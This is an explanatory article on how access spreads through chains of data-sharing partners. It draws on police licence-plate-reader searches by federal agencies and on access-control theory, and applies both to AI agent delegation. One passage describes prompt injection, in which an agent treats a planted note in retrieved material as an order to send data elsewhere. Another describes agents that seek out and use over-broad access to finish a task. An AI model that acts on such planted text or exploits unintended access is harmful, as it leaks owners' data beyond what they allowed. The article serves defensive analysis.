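# How access spreads when AI systems and their operators share permissions with partners

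## What it means for access to pass from one party to the next

Organisations often let outsiders use their data and software. A manufacturer might open its order files to a supplier, or a police department might open its camera database to the department in the next town. The outsider has its own partners, contractors and software, and some of these may gain access to what the first organisation shared, even though that organisation never dealt with them and may not know they exist. Computer scientists have studied this spread of access since the 1970s, at first inside single computer systems. It now matters for police agencies that search one another's databases and for companies whose AI systems hand each other work.

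Suppose a city's police run automated licence plate readers (ALPRs), cameras that record vehicles' plates, times and places in a searchable database. The city lets the sheriff's office in the neighbouring county search the database but has never given any federal agency access. A federal officer phones a deputy in the sheriff's office and asks where a certain car has been this week. The deputy logs in, searches for the plate and reads out the answer. The deputy used a login the city had provided, so nobody broke in, but the federal officer still got the information without using the database. Researchers at the University of Washington Center for Human Rights (UWCHR) found real searches of this kind in police records, and UWCHR's *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025) calls them "side door" searches.

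The deputy can also be software. For example, a manufacturer lets a supplier connect an AI assistant to a folder of order files so it can answer questions about deliveries. When a shipment gets stuck at a border, the assistant sends the problem and the relevant pages of the order to a freight company's AI agent. The manufacturer has an agreement with the supplier but not with the freight company, which now holds some of the manufacturer's order data.

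*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an AI agent as a system that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision in pursuit of complex goals. Most current agents have a language model at the centre, which uses outside systems by making tool calls. In a tool call, the model writes a structured request, such as "search the orders for this number", and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) explains that the tool is often a thin layer over an interface that a service already offered to other programs. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI models to tools and data sources.

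### Permission and authority

The city, the sheriff's office, the deputy and the federal officer are all *principals*. A principal is a person, organisation, program or AI agent that can hold permissions and be held accountable for using them. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, already described the principal as the unit of accountability in a computer system. AI agents fit the definition a little awkwardly because nobody can discipline a program, so in practice the operator has to be accountable for the agent. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post on agent security, therefore recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials and tying these to the operator's identity.

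A *grant* is the act or record of giving a permission under stated conditions. Its *scope* is the operations, resources, purposes and times it covers. The city's grant might let deputies search recent plate records, but not delete them, for criminal investigations until the end of the year. A database can refuse a deletion or a search after the end date. Software enforces the purpose much less effectively, because the usual check is a box where the searcher types a reason.

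Programs generally prove to a service that they have a grant by presenting a digital credential called an *access token*. Booth and colleagues describe OAuth, a standard for issuing and protecting these tokens, as the main way to authorise agents that connect through MCP. The supplier's assistant would hold a token for the manufacturer's folder, much as the deputy holds a password.

A *permission* is a recorded right to perform an operation on a resource directly. *Authority* is everything a party can bring about, including through others that act for it or pass it data. For example, a federal officer without permission to search a city's database still has authority to learn what is in it for as long as a deputy with permission will search it and share the results.

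Miller and Shapiro drew the distinction in this form in *Paradigm Regained*, adapting earlier work by Bishop and Snyder on lawful and actual transfers of rights. In their example, Alice may read a system file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text. Bob's authority to read the file then depends on Alice's permission to read it, her permission to talk to Bob, and her behaviour in sending him the copies. An administrator can look up the permissions but not the behaviour. So even a complete and accurate register of everyone entitled to search the city's plate records would not show everyone who can find out where a car has been. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal versions of Miller's definitions, and there are also formal rules for calculating how far rights can spread through a system.

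Definitions of authority vary. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines it as the resources a principal "may access" and the effects it "may produce", which sounds closer to what somebody has allowed. Miller and Shapiro's sense is more useful for the sheriff's case, where the difficulty is that the officer can get something the city did not allow.

A gap between permission and authority can be useful. Cooperation largely consists of people doing things for others who could not do them alone, and if the officer had called about a kidnapped child, the city might well have been glad that the deputy helped. An intermediary can also narrow access. A records clerk who reads each request and releases a single line of a file gives away less than a login would. Miller and Shapiro emphasize that a program between a requester and a resource can be written to hold back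 most of what it could reach. Analysts who look only at the arrangement of permissions effectively assume that every such program is hostile, which is safe but often too pessimistic.

The federal officer has *transitive access*, which is access that C gains to A's resource because A shared it with B and B shares it with, or acts for, C. *Solving the Transitive Access Problem for the Services Oriented Architecture* (Karp and Li, 2010) used the phrase for a problem among software services well before the current wave of AI agents. A *delegation chain* is a sequence of principals in which each acts with access received from the one before. The manufacturer, the supplier and the assistant form one. If the assistant also gives the freight company's agent a token to open the order files itself, that agent joins the chain.

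### Four ways access passes on

The phone call was only one way for the officer to get the plate records, and the owner's position depends a good deal on which way the officer uses.

The sheriff might have handed over the right itself. Some systems let a partner admit further users, and the sheriff could have used that power to open an account in the officer's own name. Saltzer and Schroeder call this propagation. In other systems, the right is held as a *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. Its holder can pass it to anyone they can reach. *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, concedes that nobody can take a capability away from its holder, but shows that the owner can plan ahead by giving the partner a reference to a forwarder, a small program that relays requests to the real resource. The partner can pass on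 only access to the forwarder, so when the owner switches it off, everyone further along loses access too. An owner whose system records each new grant can see the new name and remove it, but an owner who gave out capabilities without forwarders may be able to do neither.

The deputy could also have lent the officer a password. Software can do the same by copying an access token, and many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for any person or program that presents them. NIST reports that people now commonly give agents their own personal or work credentials because it is the quickest way to get an agent running. The service then cannot tell the agent from the user. South calls this impersonation and contrasts it with true delegation, in which the agent shows both whom it acts for and that it is a separate party. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues,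 specifies how a program can obtain tokens for either impersonation or delegation. With a borrowed credential, the owner sees the lender's name on everything the borrower does, and can stop the borrower only by cancelling the credential, which also locks out the lender.

In the opening case, the deputy acted on request without handing over any right or password. The supplier's assistant would be doing the same if it looked up an order because the freight company's agent asked it to. A program that uses its own access to carry out a request the requester had no right to make is called a confused deputy. The owner sees an ordinary search by an authorised user and can stop it only by cutting that user off or getting the partner to refuse such requests. According to UWCHR, some police searches of this kind came to light only because the searchers had typed the name of the federal agency, or a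 phrase such as "illegal immigration", as their reason.

The last way is to copy the data. The deputy could email the search results, or the sheriff's office could save them and send them to a fusion center, a US centre where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence. This is the simplest form of *onward sharing*. The owner can see at most the search that produced the copy, and can stop later searches but cannot retrieve the copy. In Flock Safety's plate-reader system, which UWCHR studied, the audit reports list what each user searched for but not what the search returned, and each agency decides how long to keep its results.

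A copy goes out of date. Last month's plate records will not show where the car is today, whereas a helpful deputy can search again tomorrow. However, the recipient still has the copy after the deputy retires or the city's agreement ends. A single favour usually involves both a search and a copy, since a deputy who searches on request has to send the answer somehow.

Accounts of AI delegation tend to focus on arrangements that someone set up on purpose. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, for example, sorts delegation into direct grants of permissions to an agent, proxy arrangements that run through an intermediary or a token, and temporary grants that expire. Lent passwords and forwarded files often involve no such arrangement, which is a large part of why owners lose track of them.

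### Why two-party agreements have wider effects

Sharing agreements usually have two parties for practical reasons. The city knows the sheriff, can ask what the deputies need and has someone to complain to if things go wrong. It could not sign with all of the sheriff's partners, because it has no list of them and the list changes. Software follows the same pattern. Flock's customers can share with named agencies one at a time, though they can also open their data to a whole state, to every agency within a certain distance, or nationwide. Even these broad settings determine only who may search directly.

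The effects depend on what the partner does afterwards. Suppose the sheriff joins a joint task force a year after signing with the city. More people can now get answers from the city's database, even though the city has done nothing and its agreement hasn't changed. A clause against onward sharing helps somewhat, since it makes the deputy's favour a breach. But the clause binds the sheriff and not the federal officer, and the city has to find out about the favour before it can object.

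A single partner named in an agreement sometimes includes several agencies. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines a fusion center as a collaborative effort of two or more federal, state, local or tribal agencies that pool resources, expertise or information against crime and terrorism. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Fusion Center Locations and Contact Information*, state and local bodies own and operate the centers. Under Title 6, however, the department must assign its own officers and analysts to the centers where practicable, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement is among the agencies that may supply the staff. A city that shares with a state's fusion center may therefore be sharing with an office where federal staff work.

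AI agents inherit the two-party pattern. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a model in which each pair among a user, an agent and a service must establish its own trust relationship. Adding the freight company's agent creates more pairs, but no agreement covers the whole path. No widely deployed token format carries a delegation chain in a form that a service can verify. The last service in the chain can check the credential it receives, but may have little information about who started the request or on what terms. South describes a related gap in MCP. After an agent logs in to an MCP server, that server must make its own authenticated request to the service behind it, and developers often build this second step in their own way.

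Permission for one step does not determine whether the next step is permitted. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that is allowed to read a document but not to transmit it. Whoever drafted the manufacturer's grant to the supplier was thinking about reading, so they could easily have left transmission unaddressed.

### What an AI agent changes

Much of this is true of any software and, as the example of the deputy shows, of people. An AI agent differs first in that it starts from a goal and chooses its own steps as results come in. The developers of a conventional program fix in its code which other services it can call, so the manufacturer could in principle ask for the list before signing. Zhou and Zhang describe an AI assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can produce the report by processing the records on the organisation's own machines or by using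 a hosted service, which would send them to another company. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do.

NIST expects agents to work at a speed and scale far beyond that of people, and to try several paths to a goal when the obvious one is closed. A deputy, by contrast, takes one call at a time and may start to wonder why the same officer keeps calling. A person whose grant is too broad may never discover the extra access, but an agent looking for any way to finish its task is more likely to find and use it.

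Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may influence an agent's decision from information that can authorise one. A retrieved document can supply facts for the assistant's report, but it cannot authorise sending the report to someone new. Language models take in instructions and retrieved material as one body of text, and can mistake the material for instructions. When text in such material works on the model as an instruction, the result is a *prompt injection*. People can be misled too, but a deputy who finds a note in a case file saying "send this to the following address" will normally understand that the note is not an order from the sheriff. An AI model cannot be relied on to make the equivalent judgement.

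An agent can also give work to a second agent and then change its own plan while the second continues, and a stored result can remain available after the access that produced it ends. If the manufacturer ends the supplier's access to its folder on Monday, the freight company's agent may still be working on Tuesday from pages it received the week before.

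## Working out who can reach what in a network of grants

A city can start to work out who could learn the contents of its license plate database, beyond the users it has permitted, by drawing the grants as a directed graph, which is a set of points with arrows between them. Each point represents a principal or a resource, and each arrow is labeled with what the one at its start may do to the one at its end.

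A simple graph might have three points, which stand for a federal agency F, a sheriff's office S and a city database C. S may read C, so a "read" arrow runs from S to C. F may read S's files, perhaps because they work together on a task force, so another runs from F to S. No arrow runs from F to C. The city wants to know whether F could ever come to read C, given everything F and S can do with their rights.

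### The safety question

Computer scientists use the term "safety question" for whether a given principal can ever obtain a given right. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied it in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) using an access matrix, a table with a row for each principal and a column for each resource. Each cell lists the principal's rights over the resource, so the table holds the same information as the graph. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026), which traces the field from the 1960s to AI agents, observes that systems still make each access decision about a combination of subject (the principal), object (the resource) and right.

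The table changes through a fixed set of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are in certain cells and, if they are, carries out a few steps, such as entering a right, deleting one or creating a new principal. One of the sample commands in the 1976 paper resembles the case of F, S and C. If S may read C, and F has an "indirect read" right over S, the command enters "read" in F's cell for C and then deletes it, leaving the table as it was. Harrison and colleagues still count this as a leak, because in a real system F would read the data between the two steps.

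They call a system safe for a right if no sequence of commands can ever enter the right in a cell that lacked it, and they prove that no algorithm can decide this for every system. Their proof uses permissions to simulate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. Each square of the tape is a principal, and each principal owns the next one to keep the squares in order. The rights a principal has over itself record the symbol in its square, and one extra right marks where the machine is on the tape and what state it is in. Every move of the machine is a command that changes a few of these rights. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another principal. The right that stands for the machine's final state is entered in a cell that lacked it exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can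 tell in general whether a Turing machine will do so.

The city's question is narrower because it concerns one named agency and one named database. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, corrected two errors elsewhere in the 1976 paper and proved that this question is undecidable too.

The result rules out a single method that works for all systems, but an analyst can still settle the question for a particular system or a restricted class of systems. The proof depends on commands that create a principal and give it rights at the same time, because it uses the new principals as the tape of a Turing machine. If no command can create anything, the table has finitely many possible states and a program could in principle try them all, although Harrison and colleagues show that this would probably take exponential time. Safety is also decidable if every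 command consists of a single step, but they concede that such systems are "not terribly realistic".

*On Safety in Discretionary Access Control* (Li and Tripunitara, 2005) analyses a more realistic scheme, an early one by Graham and Denning in which owners grant and delete rights, and some rights carry a flag that lets the holder pass them on. A police database whose administrators add and remove users is much more like this scheme than like a Turing machine. Li and Tripunitara's algorithm decides safety for the scheme in time that grows at most with the cube of the input size. Other researchers had concluded that safety must be undecidable wherever owners choose who gets access, which Li and Tripunitara call a myth.

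### Take and grant

The take-grant model escapes undecidability by fixing the rules in advance. According to Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, researchers developed it in response to the 1976 result. Its graphs have two kinds of points: subjects, which can act, and objects, such as files, which cannot. Besides reading and writing, a subject may have a "take" right or a "grant" right over another point. ("Grant" here means a right to hand over rights, which is narrower than a grant in the sense of any recorded permission.) Bishop, in *Applying the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets out four rules for changing the graph, where x is always a subject:

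- **Take:** if x has the take right over y, and y has some right over z, x can acquire that right over z.
- **Grant:** if x has the grant right over y, and x has some right over z, x can give y that right over z.
- **Create:** x can create a new point and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** x can give up any of its own rights over y.

With only the two read arrows in place, these rules do not help F. F and S can both create files, but neither has a take or grant right that would let it pass anything to the other.

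Suppose F also has the take right over S, perhaps because F's technicians administer S's accounts and can use its credentials. F can then take S's right to read C, which adds a read arrow directly from F to C. The same arrow appears if S has the grant right over F, for example if the city's database lets S enrol F as a user. Either way, the access is now explicit, and F would appear if the city listed everyone with rights over C.

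If two subjects cooperate, a take or grant arrow between them lets rights travel both ways, whichever way the arrow points. Suppose F has the grant right over S, so that F can give rights to S but S has no obvious way to give any back. F creates a new object, D, with take and grant rights over it, and gives S the grant right over D. S then grants D its right to read C, and F takes that right from D. Snyder illustrates the model with this sequence. A similar sequence works if S instead has the take right over F.

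An *island* is a largest possible group of subjects linked to one another by take or grant arrows, with no objects in between. Every member can get any right that another member has. Rights can also cross from one island to another through objects, along a path called a *bridge*. Only some paths are bridges, because objects cannot act. A run of take arrows all pointing the same way is a bridge, because the subject at the start can use each take right to get the next. Another kind of bridge has a single grant arrow, pointing either way, and any take arrows on either side point towards it. If two subjects only have take rights over the same object, there is no bridge, because neither can give the object a right for the other to take.

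Bishop writes *can-share*(α, x, y) for the statement that x can acquire the right α over y. It is true if x has the right already, or if all of the following hold:

1. Some point s has the right α over y.
2. Some subject x′ either is x or can pass rights to x, along a run of take arrows that ends with a grant arrow into x.
3. Some subject s′ either is s or can take rights from s, along a run of take arrows that ends at s.
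4. A series of islands, each with a bridge to the next, leads from x′ to s′.

The second and third conditions cover cases where x or s is an object and needs a subject to act for it. In the city's case, α is "read", x is F, y is C and s is S. The first three conditions hold because S can read C and both F and S are subjects. The fourth fails because F and S are separate islands with no bridge between them. If anyone adds a take or grant arrow between F and S, the two become one island and *can-share* is true.

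Bishop, in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, proves that a computer can check these conditions in time that grows linearly with the size of the graph. This holds even though subjects can create as many new points as they like, which caused the trouble in the 1976 model. Here a new point starts out attached only to its creator, so creating one cannot join two previously unconnected islands.

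In exchange for this speed, the model leaves out details that matter in a sharing agreement. Its four basic rules cannot express an end date or a permitted purpose. They also don't let the city cancel S's right, because a subject can remove only rights that it holds itself. Bishop's doctoral thesis, *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, concluded that the model could find security flaws in existing computer systems if analysts extended it suitably.

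### Following the information

F may still learn what is in the database even though *can-share* is false for F. The rules so far cover transfers of rights, and Bishop points out that they don't cover simple cases where somebody shows a user a document the user has no right to read. A second set of rules covers the movement of information. Each adds an *implicit* read arrow from x to z, which marks a path information could take but grants no rights.

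| Rule | What it needs | Who must be able to act | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | x reads y, and z writes to y | x and z | S saves search results in a shared folder, and F opens it |
| Pass | y reads z and writes to x | y | A deputy looks up a plate and emails F the answer |
| Spy | x reads y, and y reads z | x and y | F reads S's case files, which contain records S read in C |
| Find | z writes to y, and y writes to x | y and z | A city officer emails S an alert, and S forwards it to F |

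The city's graph fits the spy rule, with F as x, S as y and C as z. F reads S, S reads C, and both F and S can act. The rule therefore adds an implicit read arrow from F to C, although F has no explicit permission to read C and no way to get it. In this form, a computer can calculate the gap between permission and authority.

The same rules can also use implicit arrows. If another agency reads F's files, applying the spy rule again gives that agency an implicit read of C as well. But the take and grant rules don't apply to implicit arrows, so F cannot turn what it learns from S into a login for somebody else.

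Bishop's second test, *can-know*(x, y), is true if some sequence of rules of both kinds could bring information from y to x. Its conditions resemble those for *can-share*, except that suitable read and write arrows can also carry information between subjects. A computer can check it in linear time too. The city can therefore list the parties who could obtain a right to read C, and make a longer list of those who could learn what C contains. F appears only on the longer list.

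The model can also show whose help F needs. Bishop defines *can-snoop* for cases where someone learns what a file contains without help from anyone who already has the right to read it. F cannot do this with the original two arrows, because only S reads C and the information has to come through S. An enforceable promise from S would therefore close the path, provided S kept it. Such a promise protects much less if F has the take right over S, because F can then steal the right to read C, which in Snyder's sense means acquiring it without any original holder granting it.

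### Joining systems that are each secure

The city's graph has only one route to worry about, but when two organisations merge or connect their systems at several points, routes can combine in unintended ways. In *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation*, Gong and Qian proposed two principles for such connections, autonomy and security. Autonomy requires that any access an organisation permits internally remain possible after the connection, while security requires that any access it denies internally remain impossible, including by indirect routes.

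In their example, a corporation has just bought a research organisation. Alice, a project supervisor in the research organisation, can read Bob's files, but Bob cannot read hers. In the corporation, Diana is secretary to Charles, a vice president, and can read his files. After the purchase, it seems natural to let Charles read Alice's project papers. Somebody also proposes letting Bob read Diana's files.

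Either link would be harmless alone. If only Charles's link exists, Diana gains access to Alice's and Bob's files through him, but nobody gains access that their own organisation had denied them. The same is true if only Bob's link exists. With both links, Bob can read Diana, who can read Charles, who can read Alice, so Bob has his supervisor's access. Charles also gains an indirect route to Diana's files, through Alice and Bob. The arrows now form a cycle, and anyone on a cycle can reach everyone else on it.

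A computer can easily detect such violations by working out everything each person can reach, directly or indirectly, and then checking whether anyone has gained access within their own organisation. Gong and Qian show that the time this takes grows at most with the cube of the number of entities (their term for a person together with that person's files). A thousand entities would take something like a billion elementary steps, which is little work for a modern computer.

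Finding the best repair is much harder. In the example, deleting either of the two new links will do. In a large network, one link may belong to several harmful cycles, so deleting it could let two or three others stay. Gong and Qian prove that keeping the largest possible number of links without a violation is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Their proof uses the known hard problem of deleting the fewest arrows needed to break every cycle in a graph. The problem is still NP-complete if the aim is to preserve as much direct and indirect access as possible, instead of as many links.

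An administrator can easily find an acceptable repair by adding the proposed links one at a time and skipping any that would cause a violation. The result is safe, and no skipped link could be added back without causing a violation, but a different order might have kept more links. Finding the largest safe set is NP-complete, but this probably matters less in practice than it seems to, because links differ in value and few administrators would want the largest number for its own sake.

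The shape of the network also affects how much checking it needs. If every organisation connects only to a central one, or the connections form a tree, the whole network is secure whenever each connected pair is, so organisations can check each new partner separately. Checking pairs is not enough once the connections form a ring, because every pair can pass while the ring contains a harmful cycle. Agencies that all share with their neighbours will form many rings.

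A related problem, cascade vulnerability, arises when an intruder can move data improperly across a network of individually approved systems without defeating any system strong enough to be trusted with that flow. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) gives a fast algorithm for finding the paths that allow this.

However, Gong and Qian's security principle does not stop F from reaching C. F, S and C form a chain with no ring, and both connections pass the pairwise check. The whole chain also passes, because the principle protects only the rules inside each organisation, and F was never a user in the city's own system. The city would have to put access from F to C on a list of forbidden links. Gong and Qian's main definition of that list rules out only direct access, so F could still reach C through S. They mention a stricter version that also bans indirect access, and checking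 for violations is still fast under it. The city needs the stricter version and has to check the whole chain, since neither pair of neighbours contains both F and C.

### How far access can spread in two steps

An owner without a full graph can still calculate the maximum number of organisations within a given number of steps. Suppose every organisation shares with k others. The owner has k partners, each with k partners of its own, so at most k + k² organisations are within two steps. For k = 50, that is 2,550. A third step could add another 125,000.

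Overlap lowers these figures. If sharing is always mutual, each partner's fifty includes the owner, and the two-step total is at most 2,500. If 51 agencies all share with one another and nobody else, each has fifty partners, but two steps reach only the same fifty. Real networks fall between these extremes, and neighbouring agencies probably have many partners in common. But the calculation counts each organisation only once, however many employees, contractors and programs it has.

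Limiting the length of delegation chains would lower the ceiling. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes a framework for authorising AI agents that checks each request against the current graph of delegations and lets a delegation spread only a fixed number of steps. If k is 50, a limit of two steps caps the total at 2,550, and a limit of one step caps it at 50. But the limit applies only to delegations recorded in the authorisation system, so it would not stop S from reading a record to F over the phone.

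### Cooperation and missing arrows

In Snyder's words, *can-share* "presumes perfect cooperation from all users". Bishop similarly says that if information could have moved from one point to another, the analyst should treat it as having moved. For the city, the analyst would assume that S has read every record in C and that F has read all of S's files. In practice, S may have searched for a few dozen plates, and F may have opened one case file. The implicit arrow from F to C is the same in either case, because the model doesn't measure how much information passes.

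The usual reply is that an owner needs to know the worst case before signing, because it cannot know how its partner will behave afterwards. Harrison and colleagues similarly thought a user should at least be able to tell whether giving away a right could lead to its reaching people who were never meant to have it. This is a good reply where the data could do serious harm, since a sheriff who refuses federal requests today may lose the next election. The worst case is less useful to a city choosing between two sheriffs with links to F, because the graph would treat them alike even if one had refused such requests for years and the other never had.

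Snyder showed how to calculate the smallest number of parties who must act for a right to reach someone new, which offers a way to rank the risks. If F has the take right over S, the number is one, because F can act alone. It is also one if S has the grant right over F, but then S is the one who acts. If F has the grant right over S, both must act. The city should worry most about the first case, because F, the agency it wants to keep out, needs nobody's help.

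An owner might also want to leave trusted partners out of the calculation. Harrison and colleagues suggested deleting them from the table before asking whether a right could leak. Li and Tripunitara object that a trusted party can still serve as an intermediary. If F has the take right over S, F can use it while S does nothing, and deleting S from the graph would also delete the arrows that show this. In their analysis, trusted parties stay in the graph but never start a change.

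Simple graphs can also miss dangers that arise only when someone combines two permissions. Suppose one AI agent can read trip records that identify customers by number, and another can read the list that matches numbers to names. The agents can tell where a named person went only if they work together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) models this with arrows that have several starting points and take effect only when all of them are present. Spera proves that two agents can each be safe alone but unsafe together, and that ordinary arrows cannot represent this unless the analyst adds artificial points for the combinations. The calculation is still quick. A program starts with what the agents have, applies every rule whose conditions they meet, and repeats until nothing new appears. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) shows that this is equivalent to a standard calculation in Datalog,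 a simple logic language, so existing methods can update the answer when the system changes.

Spera examined 900 records from public benchmarks of AI systems using several tools, and found that 42.6% contained a step that depended jointly on two or more others. These were ordinary dependencies within tasks, so the figure does not measure how often combining agents causes harm. Spera works for the company Minerva CQ and says the methods are the subject of a provisional patent. Spera also acknowledges that security researchers had studied dangerous combinations for decades, and the commands in the 1976 model could already require several rights at once.

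All these methods need a complete graph, which is probably their biggest practical weakness. The city knows its own partners, but partners rarely publish lists of everyone they share with. With AI agents, some arrows may not exist until a task is under way. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that links between tools that agents reach through MCP are often missing from the source files, because a language model or a user chooses the order of the calls at run time. An analyst has to reconstruct the likely links from what each tool does.

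An incomplete graph is still useful. Under the take-grant and information-flow rules, extra arrows can only add access, so if the city finds a path from F to C, learning about more partners will not remove it. Finding no path proves very little, because S may not have disclosed every arrow. Before signing, the city could ask S who reads its files and, if S will not say, assume that anyone might.

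## How police data-sharing agreements widen access

Since 2025, journalists, activists and academics have used public-records laws to obtain search logs from American police departments' licence plate readers. The logs and related documents show four main ways one agency's plate records reach another. Two agencies can share records directly, an agency can let others across its state or the whole country search its records, an officer can run a search for someone else, or an agency can send copies to a regional or federal database.

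Most of the logs come from customers of Flock Safety, which, according to UWCHR, has more than 80,000 cameras in 49 states. Each customer's cameras form a network, and the customer's administrator chooses who else may search it. Flock offers customers a monthly organisation audit, which lists searches by the customer's own staff, and a monthly network audit, which lists searches of its cameras by outsiders. A separate sharing report lists the agencies with which the customer has one-to-one sharing.

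In July 2025, UWCHR's researchers asked 48 agencies in Washington State for all three documents, and 35 had supplied records by the time the study came out in October. The researchers then compared the network audits with the sharing reports. If an outside agency appeared in the audit but not in the sharing report, it had searched the cameras even though their owner had not named it as a partner.

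Some agencies refused to release their audits. Sedro-Woolley replied that it had never run either audit, so it had no records to release. Five other cities argued that their network audits were not public records because nobody at the agency had reviewed them. Although these were legal arguments, they suggest that several departments had never checked who was searching their cameras. The agencies that did answer were not a random sample, so UWCHR's counts are best read as minimums.

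### Direct sharing between two agencies

In direct sharing, which UWCHR calls the "front door", one agency requests access and the other's administrator accepts. The agency that owns the data learns more about who uses it through this route than through any other, because the sharing report lists the partner and the network audit records each of the partner's searches.

At least eight Washington agencies shared their networks directly with the US Border Patrol at some point in 2025. They were the Benton County Sheriff's Office and the police departments of Arlington, Auburn, Lakewood, Richland, Sunnyside, Wenatchee and Yakima. Yakima's records show that its sharing began at 6:03 p.m. on 19 May. However, the Border Patrol does not appear in a shorter sharing report from the same day or in another from August, so an administrator who read only those reports would not have learned of the sharing.

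Government Technology reported that police officials in Renton, Auburn and Lakewood learned of the Border Patrol's searches only when UWCHR told them. Auburn and Lakewood are among the eight departments, so somebody at each had presumably accepted a request. Arlington's sharing report listed hundreds of organisations across the country, and one more name could easily go unnoticed in a list that long.

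Flock had also made federal requests hard to recognise. In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, its chief executive, Langley (2025), admitted that the company had run "limited pilots" with the federal agencies Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which includes the Border Patrol, and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI). Langley also conceded that Flock had communicated poorly and had not created distinct permissions for federal users. Flock paused the pilots that August and promised to label federal agencies clearly in future.

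### Settings that open a whole network

An administrator can also open a network to many agencies at once. Flock offers a statewide lookup and a National Lookup. The network's owner joins the national one by ticking a single box, without needing a separate agreement with each agency that can then search its cameras. According to Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a National Lookup search works only for one complete plate number.

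Police departments have a strong reason to share their cameras nationally, because Flock lets them search the national network only if they do, according to *ICE, Secret Service, Navy All Had Access to Flock's Nationwide Network*. A detective who wants to trace a stolen car in Ohio has to let Ohio police search cameras in the detective's own town.

This can make a sharing report very misleading about the size of the network. Renton's report listed 91 other organisations whose networks the police department could search, but UWCHR found that the department's officers had run searches across as many as 6,511 networks. That is more than twice the maximum of 2,550 that an agency could reach in two steps if every agency had fifty partners, and Renton's officers needed only one step. The audit did not name the 6,511 networks, so the department could not have used it to find out whose cameras its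 officers were searching.

The Border Patrol searched the networks of at least ten Washington police departments that had not explicitly authorised it: Black Diamond, Centralia, Chehalis, East Wenatchee, Eatonville, Ellensburg, Grandview, Mukilteo, Prosser and Renton. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights (UWCHR) calls this "back door" access. Dozens of Border Patrol users made thousands of searches between May and August 2025, entering reasons such as "USBP" and "immigration". Some entered reasons that suggested ordinary criminal cases, such as "narcotics trafficking", and others entered only "investigation".

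UWCHR could not establish how the Border Patrol gained access. Either Flock had given it access to the national system, or the departments had ticked the National Lookup box without realising that it included federal agencies. The records did not show whether the box was ticked. Flock replied in its *Statement in response to recent reports* that it never enrols agencies in automatic sharing or shares a customer's data without the customer's knowledge or permission. But Langley had promised in August that "moving forward" Flock would not add federal users to the lookups, which suggests it had been adding them before. If so, the departments may have agreed to a national lookup without knowing who was included.

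In Washington, Border Patrol searches appeared in the audits of 17 agencies, counting both routes. 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* drew on data from three police departments and found the same pattern well beyond Washington.

UWCHR found only three jurisdictions with no sign of Border Patrol searches or immigration searches by other police: Kittitas County, Mount Vernon and Olympia. The study suggests this is because they shared data only within Washington, but its table doesn't quite support that explanation. Kittitas County had out-of-state partners, and its audit covered just one month. Renton and Prosser listed no out-of-state partners, yet the Border Patrol searched the data of both.

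On this route, the owner can see each outside search in its network audit, but an administrator who checks only the sharing report will see nothing wrong. In May 2025, a sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, ran a nationwide search that included cameras in Prosser and Yakima, Washington. It gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female." Flock says that the woman's family feared she was hurt, that deputies were looking for her as a missing person, and that she was never under criminal investigation. UWCHR cites later reporting that officers had considered criminal charges. Washington law protects abortion, but neither city had any say in whether its cameras were included.

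### Searches run for another agency

An officer can run a "side door" search, as the deputy did for the federal officer, without a new setting, a new document or anyone else's agreement.

The best-known evidence comes from Danville, a small city in Illinois. Its police department released a log of searches that had included its cameras, most of them run by other departments around the country. Anonymous researchers obtained the log and gave it to 404 Media, which published *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* in May 2025. Its reporters found more than 4,000 statewide and national lookups that local and state police had made at the federal government's request, as an informal favour, or with a potential immigration focus. Officers had typed reasons such as "ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement) and "illegal immigration". The searches ran from June 2024 to early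 May 2025, according to Reason's *Illinois Cops Gave ICE Access to More Than 5,000 Surveillance Cameras Nationwide*. The Barbed Wire (2025), a Texas news outlet, reviewed the data independently.

The figure of 4,000 includes searches that only appeared to concern immigration, and police in some states may lawfully help enforce immigration law. It also leaves out any search done as a favour for which the officer typed something vague. The true number of requests from ICE could therefore be lower or higher.

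Searches for HSI are particularly hard to classify. The agency has traditionally investigated crimes such as drug trafficking and child exploitation, but UWCHR cites reports that about 90% of its investigations staff moved to deportation work in 2025. Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock Safety’s license plate readers used for immigration enforcement* (2025) reports that Danville's log also recorded searches by police in two Georgia cities: four by Doraville police on 31 January 2025 with "ICE" as the reason, and 39 by Cartersville police for HSI. The Cartersville searches might include drug cases, deportations or both.

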